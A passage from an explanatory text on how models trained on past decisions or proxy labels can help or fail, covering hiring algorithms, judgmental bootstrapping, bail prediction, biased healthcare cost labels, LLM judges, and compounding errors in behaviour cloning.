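According to Cowgill, the effects were strongest for candidates whom screeners usually rejected but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because the March 2020 draft's section on the role of noise has a heading but no text. The random draw supports the main finding, that the algorithm found good candidates whom the screeners would have missed, whether or not noise explains it. But that finding comes from one job at one site of one company.

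Another field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found that an AI assessment tool predicted applicants' later employment success substantially better than human recruiters did. This supports the claim that recruiters overlook good candidates, but not the more specific claim about noise.

### Why a negative weight can help the people it penalises

Suppose a firm interviews anyone who scores at least 60 points. Its screeners deduct 30 points from applicants without an elite degree, and an algorithm trained on their decisions deducts 10. An applicant without such a degree earns 75 points for everything else. The screeners would give her 45 points and reject her, but the algorithm would give her 65, enough for an interview. The algorithm puts a negative weight on lacking an elite degree, yet replacing the screeners with it helps her.

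The weight on a degree determines how the algorithm ranks two applicants who differ only in their degree. The algorithm's effect on an applicant is the change in their chance of selection when the firm switches from screeners to the algorithm, so it also depends on what the screeners would have done. Readers therefore can't tell whom an algorithm helps from its published weights alone.

Cowgill reports that weights and effects often had opposite signs in the hiring experiment. The two-candidate model can't produce this result, although Cowgill's theory paper presents it as a proposition of the model. In the model, the algorithm always picks the better type if the weight is positive and never does if it is negative, so the weight and the effect always have the same sign and differ only in size. At q = 0.45, for example, the weight is 0.27 − 0.22 = 0.05, while the better type's chance of selection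 rises from 45% to 100%. Opposite signs require other factors in the score, as in the example with points.

In 2015, Amazon tested and soon scrapped a hiring algorithm that downgraded women's résumés. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* quotes the marketing scholar Morewedge, who attributes this to bias in the hiring decisions of Amazon's managers. Women made up only 39% of the company's workforce that year. Whether the tool would have selected fewer women than the managers did depends on how heavily the managers marked women down. Either way, a company may have legal or moral reasons to reject such a penalty.

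### When a model of a judge beats the judge

Psychologists noticed much earlier that a model of a person's judgments can outperform the person. In *judgmental bootstrapping*, a researcher fits a simple formula to someone's judgments, without needing to know any outcomes, and then uses the formula in place of the person.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 11 personality-test scores per patient to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the ratings and each formula's predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

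For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula fitted to their judgments was more accurate than they were. The gain was small, with an average correlation with the diagnosis of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. The advantage also held for patients the formulas weren't fitted to. When Goldberg fitted them to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still did better than the psychologist.

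The comparison follows from two equations:

Accuracy of the judge = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Accuracy of the model = G·Re

Rs measures how closely a weighted sum can reproduce the judge's ratings, and Re measures how closely the best weighted sum can predict the diagnosis. G is the correlation between those two sums. C measures whether the judge's departures from the first sum tend to be in the right direction.

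For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by 0.77 lowers this by about 0.07, because the psychologist didn't follow the formula consistently. The second term adds back about 0.05, because the departures from the formula contained some valid judgement. The model was more accurate than the psychologist because this gain was smaller than the loss. In one of the seven groups of patients, the departures were more useful, and the typical psychologist's accuracy was 0.20 compared with the model's 0.13.

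Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave an accuracy of 0.35, and a model of those averaged ratings did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the individual inconsistency, so the model had little left to remove.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed several similar results and compared models of judges with even simpler formulas. In one study, students predicted the first-year grades of psychology graduate students from ten measures. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, and models of their predictions reached 0.50. Formulas with random weights reached 0.51 when each weight had a sensible sign (positive or negative), and formulas with equal weights reached 0.60. The judges knew whether each measure should raise or lower the predicted grade, but the weights they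 gave the measures added no accuracy. Much of the benefit of replacing judges with models of their judgments therefore seems to come from applying any sensible formula consistently.

Dawes knew of only one published study in which models of people's judgments did not outperform the people themselves. In it, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and the models of them 72%. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very uneven distributions, and found that 72% of the models were then more accurate than their officers. Whether a model outperforms the person it was trained on can therefore depend on how the researcher prepares the features.

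Bootstrapping removes a judge's inconsistency but keeps any mistake the judge makes consistently. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will also give that information the wrong weight. In Cowgill's model, the algorithm is likewise consistent but wrong at q = 0.3.

### Is the variation really noise?

Cowgill's argument holds only if the shocks are unrelated to how well candidates would do. If the screeners are responding to hidden information, training on the same records can lead to a much worse result.

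Suppose that, in the table row where screeners pick the better type 45% of the time, they do so only after a phone call to a former employer goes well. Candidates of this type pass 60% of the time after a good call, but only 10% otherwise. The other type always passes 40% of the time. The records look exactly as before, with the two types contributing 27 and 22 percentage points to the screeners' 49% pass rate. The algorithm again always picks the first type, but its pass rate is now 0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 10% = 32.5%, because it also picks the candidates whose calls went badly. The screeners' seemingly noisy choices reflected skill, and the type that the algorithm prefers is worse on average.

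*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) tested which of these descriptions fits bail judges in New York City. Judges see things the record leaves out, such as a defendant's demeanour in court. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, using only recorded features and no information about what defendants did after release. If the unrecorded factors helped judges assess risk, this "predicted judge" should do worse than the real ones.

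To compare them fairly, the researchers started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges. They then used the model to choose whom else to detain, beginning with the people who had the highest predicted chance of being jailed. Since all these defendants had been released, their outcomes were known.

Compared with the most lenient fifth, the next fifth of judges detained 6.6 percentage points more defendants and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear in court. With the same increase in detention, the predicted judge would have reduced failures to appear by 13.4%. Alternatively, it could have matched the judges' 9.9% by detaining only 4.7 percentage points more. This was about half of the improvement available from a model trained on the defendants' outcomes. (Whether such a model should overrule judges is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

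Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the predicted judge did better than real judges only because it pooled the opinions of many judges, much as Goldberg's average did. They built separate models of individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, and these models also outperformed the actual judges. The predicted judge also did better than real judges in a national dataset of felony defendants.

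The researchers conclude that the unrecorded factors acted as noise rather than useful information. This result is an average, so some judges, or some of the things they notice, may still improve decisions. As with Goldberg's psychologists, a model can outperform people overall even if it discards a little valid judgement.

In a similar check in the hiring experiment, screeners rated the flagged candidates who had been given automatic interviews. On their own, the ratings helped to predict who would pass, but they added nothing once Cowgill accounted for the algorithm's score. However, the screeners knew that the algorithm had approved these candidates, and that seems to have swayed them, because they agreed with it 85% of the time, compared with 60% when they judged independently. The ratings also covered only flagged candidates, so they can't show whether screeners knew something useful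 about the people the algorithm passed over.

An employer can look for noise before building an algorithm. Cowgill points to noise audits, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues described as a way to measure inconsistency in an organisation's decisions. For example, the employer could give several screeners the same résumés, or give one screener the same résumé twice, some weeks apart. Any disagreement can't come from hidden facts about the candidate, because the résumé is the same each time. But if screeners normally also phone former employers, the audit won't measure how much of the variation in their real decisions comes from those calls.

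## What if the recorded label is not what the decision was about?

A policy can go wrong even when every recorded case has an accurate label. The label may show how patients fared under a treatment that the policy would withhold. It may measure something convenient, such as cost, instead of what matters. Or the people who supplied it may have answered a different question from the one the policy has to decide.

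### Outcomes that already include treatment

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One model produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death below that of other patients.

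Suppose that 90% of asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 5% die, and the other 10% get ordinary care, where 25% die. Then

P(death | asthma) = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%

If 11% of patients without asthma die and fewer than 10% of asthmatic patients do, a model will correctly put asthmatic patients at lower risk. But a hospital that treated everyone with a predicted risk below 10% as an outpatient would send the asthmatic patients home, and a quarter of them might die. The model estimated their chance of death with the treatment they usually receive, while the hospital needed to know their chance of death without it. The estimate of a quarter may be too low, because the asthmatic patients who received only ordinary care were probably the mildest cases.

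Whether the prediction is valid therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, gives the example of an insurer that wants to forecast deaths and set money aside. The insurer should count asthma as lowering the risk, as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatic patients in the same way. A hospital deciding whom to admit should not. (If it did act on the prediction, it would also change the treatment that its later records reflect, a problem for a later section.)

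A held-out test doesn't reveal the danger, because the held-out patients received the same care as the training patients. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. Both models had learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see and change that weight in the logistic regression, and they had no way to find out what else the network had learned.

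Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, to fit a more accurate model that doctors could still inspect. The model adds up contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features, and displays each one as a graph. It again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. Predicted risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, probably because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked healthy. The model would therefore underestimate risk for patients whose hospital skipped the test for some other reason, such as cost.

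An expert can repair such a model by deleting asthma's contribution or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana argues that removing asthma from the data before training doesn't solve the problem. One likely reason is that the model could recover part of the pattern from related features, such as wheezing. The expert still has to choose the new weight by judgement, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

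### Predicting cost instead of need

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. They often use commercial algorithms to select these patients by predicting their future medical costs. Here cost is a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race as a feature. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

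The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. If R is the score, C the cost and H the number of chronic conditions, then

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. When a hospital spends less on one group than on another that is equally ill, an accurate prediction of spending will understate the first group's need.

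To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap in health. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model put at highest risk. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

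| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at finding what its developers trained it to find, but only by a few percentage points. The choice of label almost doubled the share of Black patients, though a developer who looked only at those columns might think it hardly mattered.

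Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Using the same features and training process, but a new label that combined health and cost, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

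The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it counts only diagnosed illnesses, and someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed ones. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same gap in direct measurements, such as blood pressure and blood sugar. But the programme aims to help the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the sickest. A label for benefit would require knowing how the same patients would have fared with and without the programme.

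### How an extra feature can make a score worse

Sometimes nobody can record the right label. Courts know who was arrested but not everyone who committed a crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a model is trained on a proxy such as arrests, adding more features can make it worse at predicting the outcome that matters, even as it gets better at predicting the proxy.

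Suppose that two neighbourhoods have 200 residents each. In both, 100 residents commit an offence every year and the other 100 never do. Each year, police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood, which they patrol heavily, and a fifth of those in the second. After one year, the residents without an arrest look like this:

| | Heavy policing | Light policing |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with no arrest | 150 | 180 |
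| Will offend next year | 50 (33%) | 80 (44%) |
| Police will arrest next year | 25 (17%) | 16 (9%) |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour where police catch more offenders. So among people with clean records, those in a heavily policed neighbourhood are less likely to offend than those elsewhere, even though they are more likely to be arrested. If a developer adds neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrest, the model will raise its estimates for the group that offends less.

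To state the general result, let Y be the outcome that matters, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z the extra feature. The simple model predicts E[Y′ | X], and the complex one predicts E[Y′ | X, Z]. If g is the complex prediction minus the simple one, the theorem proved by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues amounts to

error with Z − error without Z = E[g²] − 2E[Cov(g, Y | X)]

Error here means the average squared difference between the prediction and Y. The term E[g²] is the variation that Z adds to the predictions, and it is never negative. The covariance measures whether Z moves the predictions in the right direction among people who are alike in X. If Z moves them in the wrong direction, the covariance is negative and the error must rise.

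The researchers derive a simpler condition for a single feature that enters the prediction linearly, as f(X) + cZ with c not equal to zero. The developer should leave Z out if

sign E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = −sign E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

Adding a feature makes predictions of the true outcome less accurate if, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. The same is true if the feature is unrelated to the true outcome. Even a feature that moves predictions in the right direction increases the error if the covariance between g, the change it makes to the prediction, and Y, the true outcome, is less than half of E[g²]. However, if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, more features will generally help.

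A developer can calculate the relationship between Z and the proxy from the data, but the relationship between Z and the true outcome usually requires an assumption. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed how much this assumption matters, using 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending. Adding location made predictions of offending worse if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. It improved predictions if they assumed that such people offended sufficiently more. The exercise can't settle whether courts should use location, but it shows that a developer would need to know how offending differs between these groups to decide.

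The healthcare data provide a better test, because they include a measure of need. The researchers used a synthetic version that Obermeyer's group had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with only the 128 that described current health, which left out demographics and past spending. For every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients. A developer who can't replace a biased label may therefore still improve a score by removing features that mainly predict the bias.

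### When people describe facts but the policy needs verdicts

A developer who wants to automate a dress code could ask people whether each photo violates the code, or ask them whether the outfit exposes a lot of skin and have a program mark every "yes" as a violation. The second method seems more objective. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether the two methods give the same answers.

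The researchers wrote simple codes for clothing at work or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum, each prohibiting three features. For each setting they collected 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then selected their reasons.

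The descriptive condition produced more violations in all four settings. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between conditions by an average of about 10 percentage points per item for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs. Some items had fewer violations in the descriptive condition, so the net excess was smaller, at less than 8 points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. The differences were often largest for disputed items. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, 63% received significantly different labels in the two conditions.

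Part of the gap could come from combining three answers. If people had an independent 10% chance of wrongly reporting each feature, they would mark 27% of harmless items as violations. But this can't explain the whole gap, because people in the normative condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether the answers differed because people who read the rule knew more about the situation. In a control condition, people answered the factual questions with some context but without seeing the rule. For example, they knew that the question was whether the clothes suited an office or school. Their answers still differed significantly from the verdicts in the normative condition. The added context made no significant difference to the descriptive answers for meals and dogs, but for comments it raised the share of items with a significant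 gap from about 4% to 10%.

The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations, because a wrong verdict can harm someone. Suppose a person is 60% sure that a dog counts as "large". If they consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, they should answer "yes" when asked whether the dog is large. If they consider a wrongful accusation three times as bad as a missed violation, they should find a violation only when they are at least 75% sure. The same person can therefore say that the dog is large and that it doesn't break the rule against large dogs. The experiment's results are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others.

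Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on verdicts from the normative condition. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and found too many violations in all four settings. The average loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

If a landlord wants to apply a rule as people would, the stricter model is wrong. A landlord who prefers strict enforcement should choose it deliberately rather than get it as a side effect of how someone worded a labelling task. The size of the gap may differ elsewhere, since the rules were fictional and all the labellers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The simplest safeguard the researchers propose is to test a model on verdicts collected for the setting where it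 will be used.

### Language models as judges and moderators

Developers now use language models to moderate online content and grade other models' answers. These models can consider more than a list of prohibited features. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) compared language models with people on cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict, such as a well-behaved guide dog in a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbance. Both people and models considered purpose as well as wording. The models' judgments closely tracked those of 115 people, even on stories written after the models' training data ended.

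Other comparisons have found language models stricter than people. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two models and three human annotators judged whether responses followed a documented cultural norm. The annotators accepted 59.0% of the responses, and the models accepted 48.6% and 49.5%. The model was stricter in about 86% of disagreements. The sample was small, with 65 responses and 105 human labels. People and models had the same information and choice of labels, so the gap can't come from asking one group for facts and the other for verdicts.

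*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar tendency in grading. On one set of essays, 99.5% of one automated judge's errors were scores below the human label. Random mistakes in the human labels would have produced errors both above and below it. The evidence was weaker on most of the other tasks, and the study did not establish a cause. On social norms, *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that language models were more inclined than people to punish violations and to intervene.

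Whether models are stricter or more lenient than people depends on the norm. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared how models and people rated short stories about moral violations. On average, models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, but violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. A single correction for strictness would therefore move some of the models' ratings further from people's.

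Splitting a judgement into small checks can also reduce accuracy when the whole question is factual. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) had language models decide whether reference texts supported an answer. On one dataset, a single overall judgement was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate than checking the answer's claims one by one. The advantage was smaller on a second dataset, and on a third the separate checks did at least as well.

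In content moderation, the kind of mistake a model makes depends on the rule. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four language models separate rules about offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. The models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language under the first rule, but to miss violations of the other two. On one set of social-media comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about harmful intent 92% of the time but found only a quarter of the comments that had it. Its accuracy could still be high because harmful intent was rare in that dataset.

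Models also often gave a text the same verdict under two rules that required different verdicts. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by comparing pairs of answers, because a model that ignores the rules can still be right fairly often under each one.

However, Zhang and colleagues took their labels from another language model, GPT-4.1, which scored each text on six features, and then used fixed thresholds to turn the scores into verdicts. Balagopalan and colleagues had found that deriving verdicts from features this way can overstate violations. Zhang and colleagues report that human annotators substantially agreed with the labels on a sample, but some of the models' apparent mistakes may still reflect where they set the thresholds.

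## Why does copying past decisions fail over a sequence of steps?

A driver's decision to turn the wheel changes where the car is and what the driver sees next, whereas a loan officer's decision on one application doesn't change the next applicant's file. Developers of robots and self-driving cars often train policies for tasks like driving, where each action affects later situations, by *behaviour cloning*. They record the situations an expert met and the actions the expert took, and fit a policy that predicts the action from the situation. As in lending, the aim is to copy past decisions.

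Careful drivers stay near the centre of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. If a cloned policy steers slightly wrong when it is driving, it brings the car into a situation that the expert never met. It has little basis for choosing the next action there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. The policy's own actions therefore cause covariate shift, in which the mix of situations changes but what the expert would do in each one stays the same.

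### How a 1% error rate grows

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the policy picks the wrong action in 1% of the situations that the expert meets. If it recovers from each error immediately, about 1 step will be wrong. If it never recovers from its first error, every later step will be wrong too. The chance that step t is wrong is 1 − 0.99^t, and adding this up over 100 steps gives about 37 wrong steps.

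Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on this growth:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a run, π is the learned policy, π* is the expert, T is the number of steps, and ε is the policy's error rate, averaged over the situations the expert meets. The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1, and it holds whether or not the policy can recover from a mistake.

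| Error rate per step | Steps | Wrong steps, each error repaired at once | Wrong steps, no recovery | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

If a policy can't recover from an error, doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the number of wrong steps. The upper bound on wrong steps is even higher because errors may happen early. For example, a policy that always errs on the first of 100 steps and never on the other 99 has an average error rate of 1% along the expert's route, but all 100 steps can go wrong when the policy acts on its own.

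A random held-out test can't tell these cases apart, because it uses only situations from the expert's runs.

### Asking the expert to label the policy's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a policy on the recordings.
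2. The policy performs the task, and the developer records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The developer adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on everything.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The data now include the situations the policy's own mistakes lead to. For DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the best available policy's error rate on the collected situations. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action ruins the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

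Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more data, because the human expert's laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. Each round required about 1,000 expert labels, so at five decisions a second, the full 20 rounds amount to a little over an hour of driving.

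An hour of an expert's time is a small demand for a game, but the work is awkward. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the expert has to give rapid commands without controlling the machine, and so without seeing their effect. On a real road, someone would also have to let an imperfect policy drive into dangerous situations.

### When longer tasks are no harder

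Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that quadratic growth isn't inherent in learning from recordings. They trained policies with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by −log p when it gives probability p to the expert's action. Developers of language models already use this loss. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

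J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is total reward rather than cost, R is the maximum total reward per run, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. The task length T does not appear.

The proof counts runs in which the policy disagrees with the expert at least once, rather than counting individual wrong steps. The policy and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the share of these runs is the same whichever of them is in control. A policy that errs independently on 1% of steps would disagree with the expert at least once in 63% of 100-step demonstrations, so a few demonstrations are usually enough to rule it out if a better candidate exists.

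The result assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's own. It also assumes that the total reward has a fixed limit and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T. If the developer fits a separate policy for each step, the growth can be quadratic again, and DAgger can help. The number of demonstrations needed can also become quadratic again if the expert's actions vary at random.

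Spencer and colleagues had earlier distinguished two kinds of cases in which the candidate policies do not include the expert's. If the expert occasionally visits every situation the policy will reach, a developer with a simulator can find out where the policy goes and give more weight to demonstrations from those situations, which keeps the growth proportional to T. If the expert never visits some of those situations, the overlap condition fails and the developer needs more help from the expert.

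### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A policy can match an expert's chess moves exactly, but it can't match a steering angle to every decimal place. The result then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Suppose a robot adds a new error of 1 mm at each step, and each step also multiplies the existing deviation by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, the deviation levels off at 10 mm, but with a factor of 1.1, it would reach 138 metres after 100 steps.

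The factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks at each step depends on both the machine and the policy. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learned policy can make deviations grow exponentially even if they shrink when the machine runs alone and when the expert controls it. The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which machine it has, and imitating either expert would destabilise the other's machine. Doing nothing would be stable on both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any attempt at imitation therefore risks amplifying errors on one of the machines.

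This result covers smooth policies that choose each action from the current state, with no randomness or with random noise that is the same in every state. It need not hold for more complex policies or when the demonstrations are varied enough. But if the machine may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the expert's ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Both results concern the hardest tasks. In an experiment by Foster and colleagues with a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, performance did not get worse as the task got longer.

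Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two common remedies.

With *action chunking*, the policy plans several actions at once and carries them out before observing the situation again. If the machine is stable by itself, deviations shrink while the policy isn't reacting to them. The total error then stays within a constant factor of the error on the expert's own runs, however long the task is. The chunks can be fairly short, but the policy has to execute them. Planning ahead and then using only the first action doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues warn that chunking is "not a silver bullet". Robot arms usually need a separate low-level controller to provide the stability chunking relies on.

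The other remedy also works for some unstable machines. While the expert is in control, the developer adds small random disturbances to the executed actions but records the actions the expert intended, so the recordings show how the expert recovers. The developer mixes these recordings with undisturbed demonstrations, because a policy trained only on disturbed runs can drift away from the expert's normal path. This method takes one round of data collection, and the developer doesn't need to consult the expert about the policy's mistakes. But it requires smooth dynamics and an expert who can correct small deviations.

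Stability may not explain why chunking works so well in practice. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunking helps mainly because the expert acts on what they remember. Suppose a person pauses for two seconds before lifting an object. A policy that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell how long it has already waited, so it may wait too long or not at all. A policy that executes a long chunk can reproduce the whole pause.

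Zeng and colleagues compared demonstrations from experts that relied on memory with those from experts that used only the current state. Policies trained on demonstrations from experts without memory generally did best when they executed one action at a time. On a furniture-assembly task, measures to reduce compounding errors had a much smaller effect than the type of expert. Once the policies could see enough of the past, executing long chunks of actions no longer helped. These results don't refute the stability theorems, and Zhang and colleagues found a benefit from chunking with an expert that had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest chunking helped there because there was less training data, or because keeping only the expert's successful runs made its behaviour depend on the past.

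### Copying a signal that accompanied the action

A cloned policy can also rely on the wrong cue. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and switches between accelerating and braking once every ten seconds. A policy that repeats the previous action will match 99% of the driver's decisions. When the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so if it starts by accelerating, it will never brake.

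de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied policies that mistake something that accompanied the expert's action for its cause. They give the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, and so never start braking. Hiding the dashboard would make it drive better. In the arrest example, an extra feature did harm because the label was a proxy. Here the label is correct, but the link between the light and the need to brake disappears once the policy is in control. (Agents trained by reward can similarly pursue a goal that merely went along with the reward, as the next section explains.)

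De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the policy's input. In Atari games, for instance, they displayed it as a number on the screen. Policies trained with and without this addition all had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others or never played as well. In Pong, adding the previous action improved the policy's score on held-out demonstrations but made it play worse.

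They also cited an earlier experiment on driving in a realistic video game. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had more collisions, 6.5 compared with 3.4, though these numbers varied a lot.

To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs. They then chose a subset by asking the expert about situations where the subsets led to different actions, or by running the resulting policies and comparing their rewards. The first method needed far fewer expert labels than DAgger, but both methods need information beyond the original recordings.

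More recently, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube and pass it from one arm to the other (*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*). Six other cubes, irrelevant to the task, always lay in the same places. The robot succeeded in 89% of trials with those cubes present, but in only 23% after the researchers removed them. A version that searched for the relevant parts of the image, much as de Haan and colleagues had done, succeeded in 82%. A version that used a random selection of image features succeeded in 48%, so the search accounted for much, but not all, of the improvement.

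Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to causal confusion, but the irrelevant cubes never moved during training, so their positions couldn't have indicated which action came next. The robot may simply have failed to handle an unfamiliar picture. Training with varied numbers and positions of cubes also raised the success rate to between 34% and 91%, depending on how closely the training scenes resembled the test. Tests that separate correlated factors, described in a later section, could help distinguish these explanations.

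Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found a case where the confusion follows from the mathematics. They trained a small module to correct a large, fixed robot model, using the moments when a human operator took over. The training label was the operator's action minus the model's, so if the model would move 5 mm and the operator moves 7 mm, the correct label is 2 mm.

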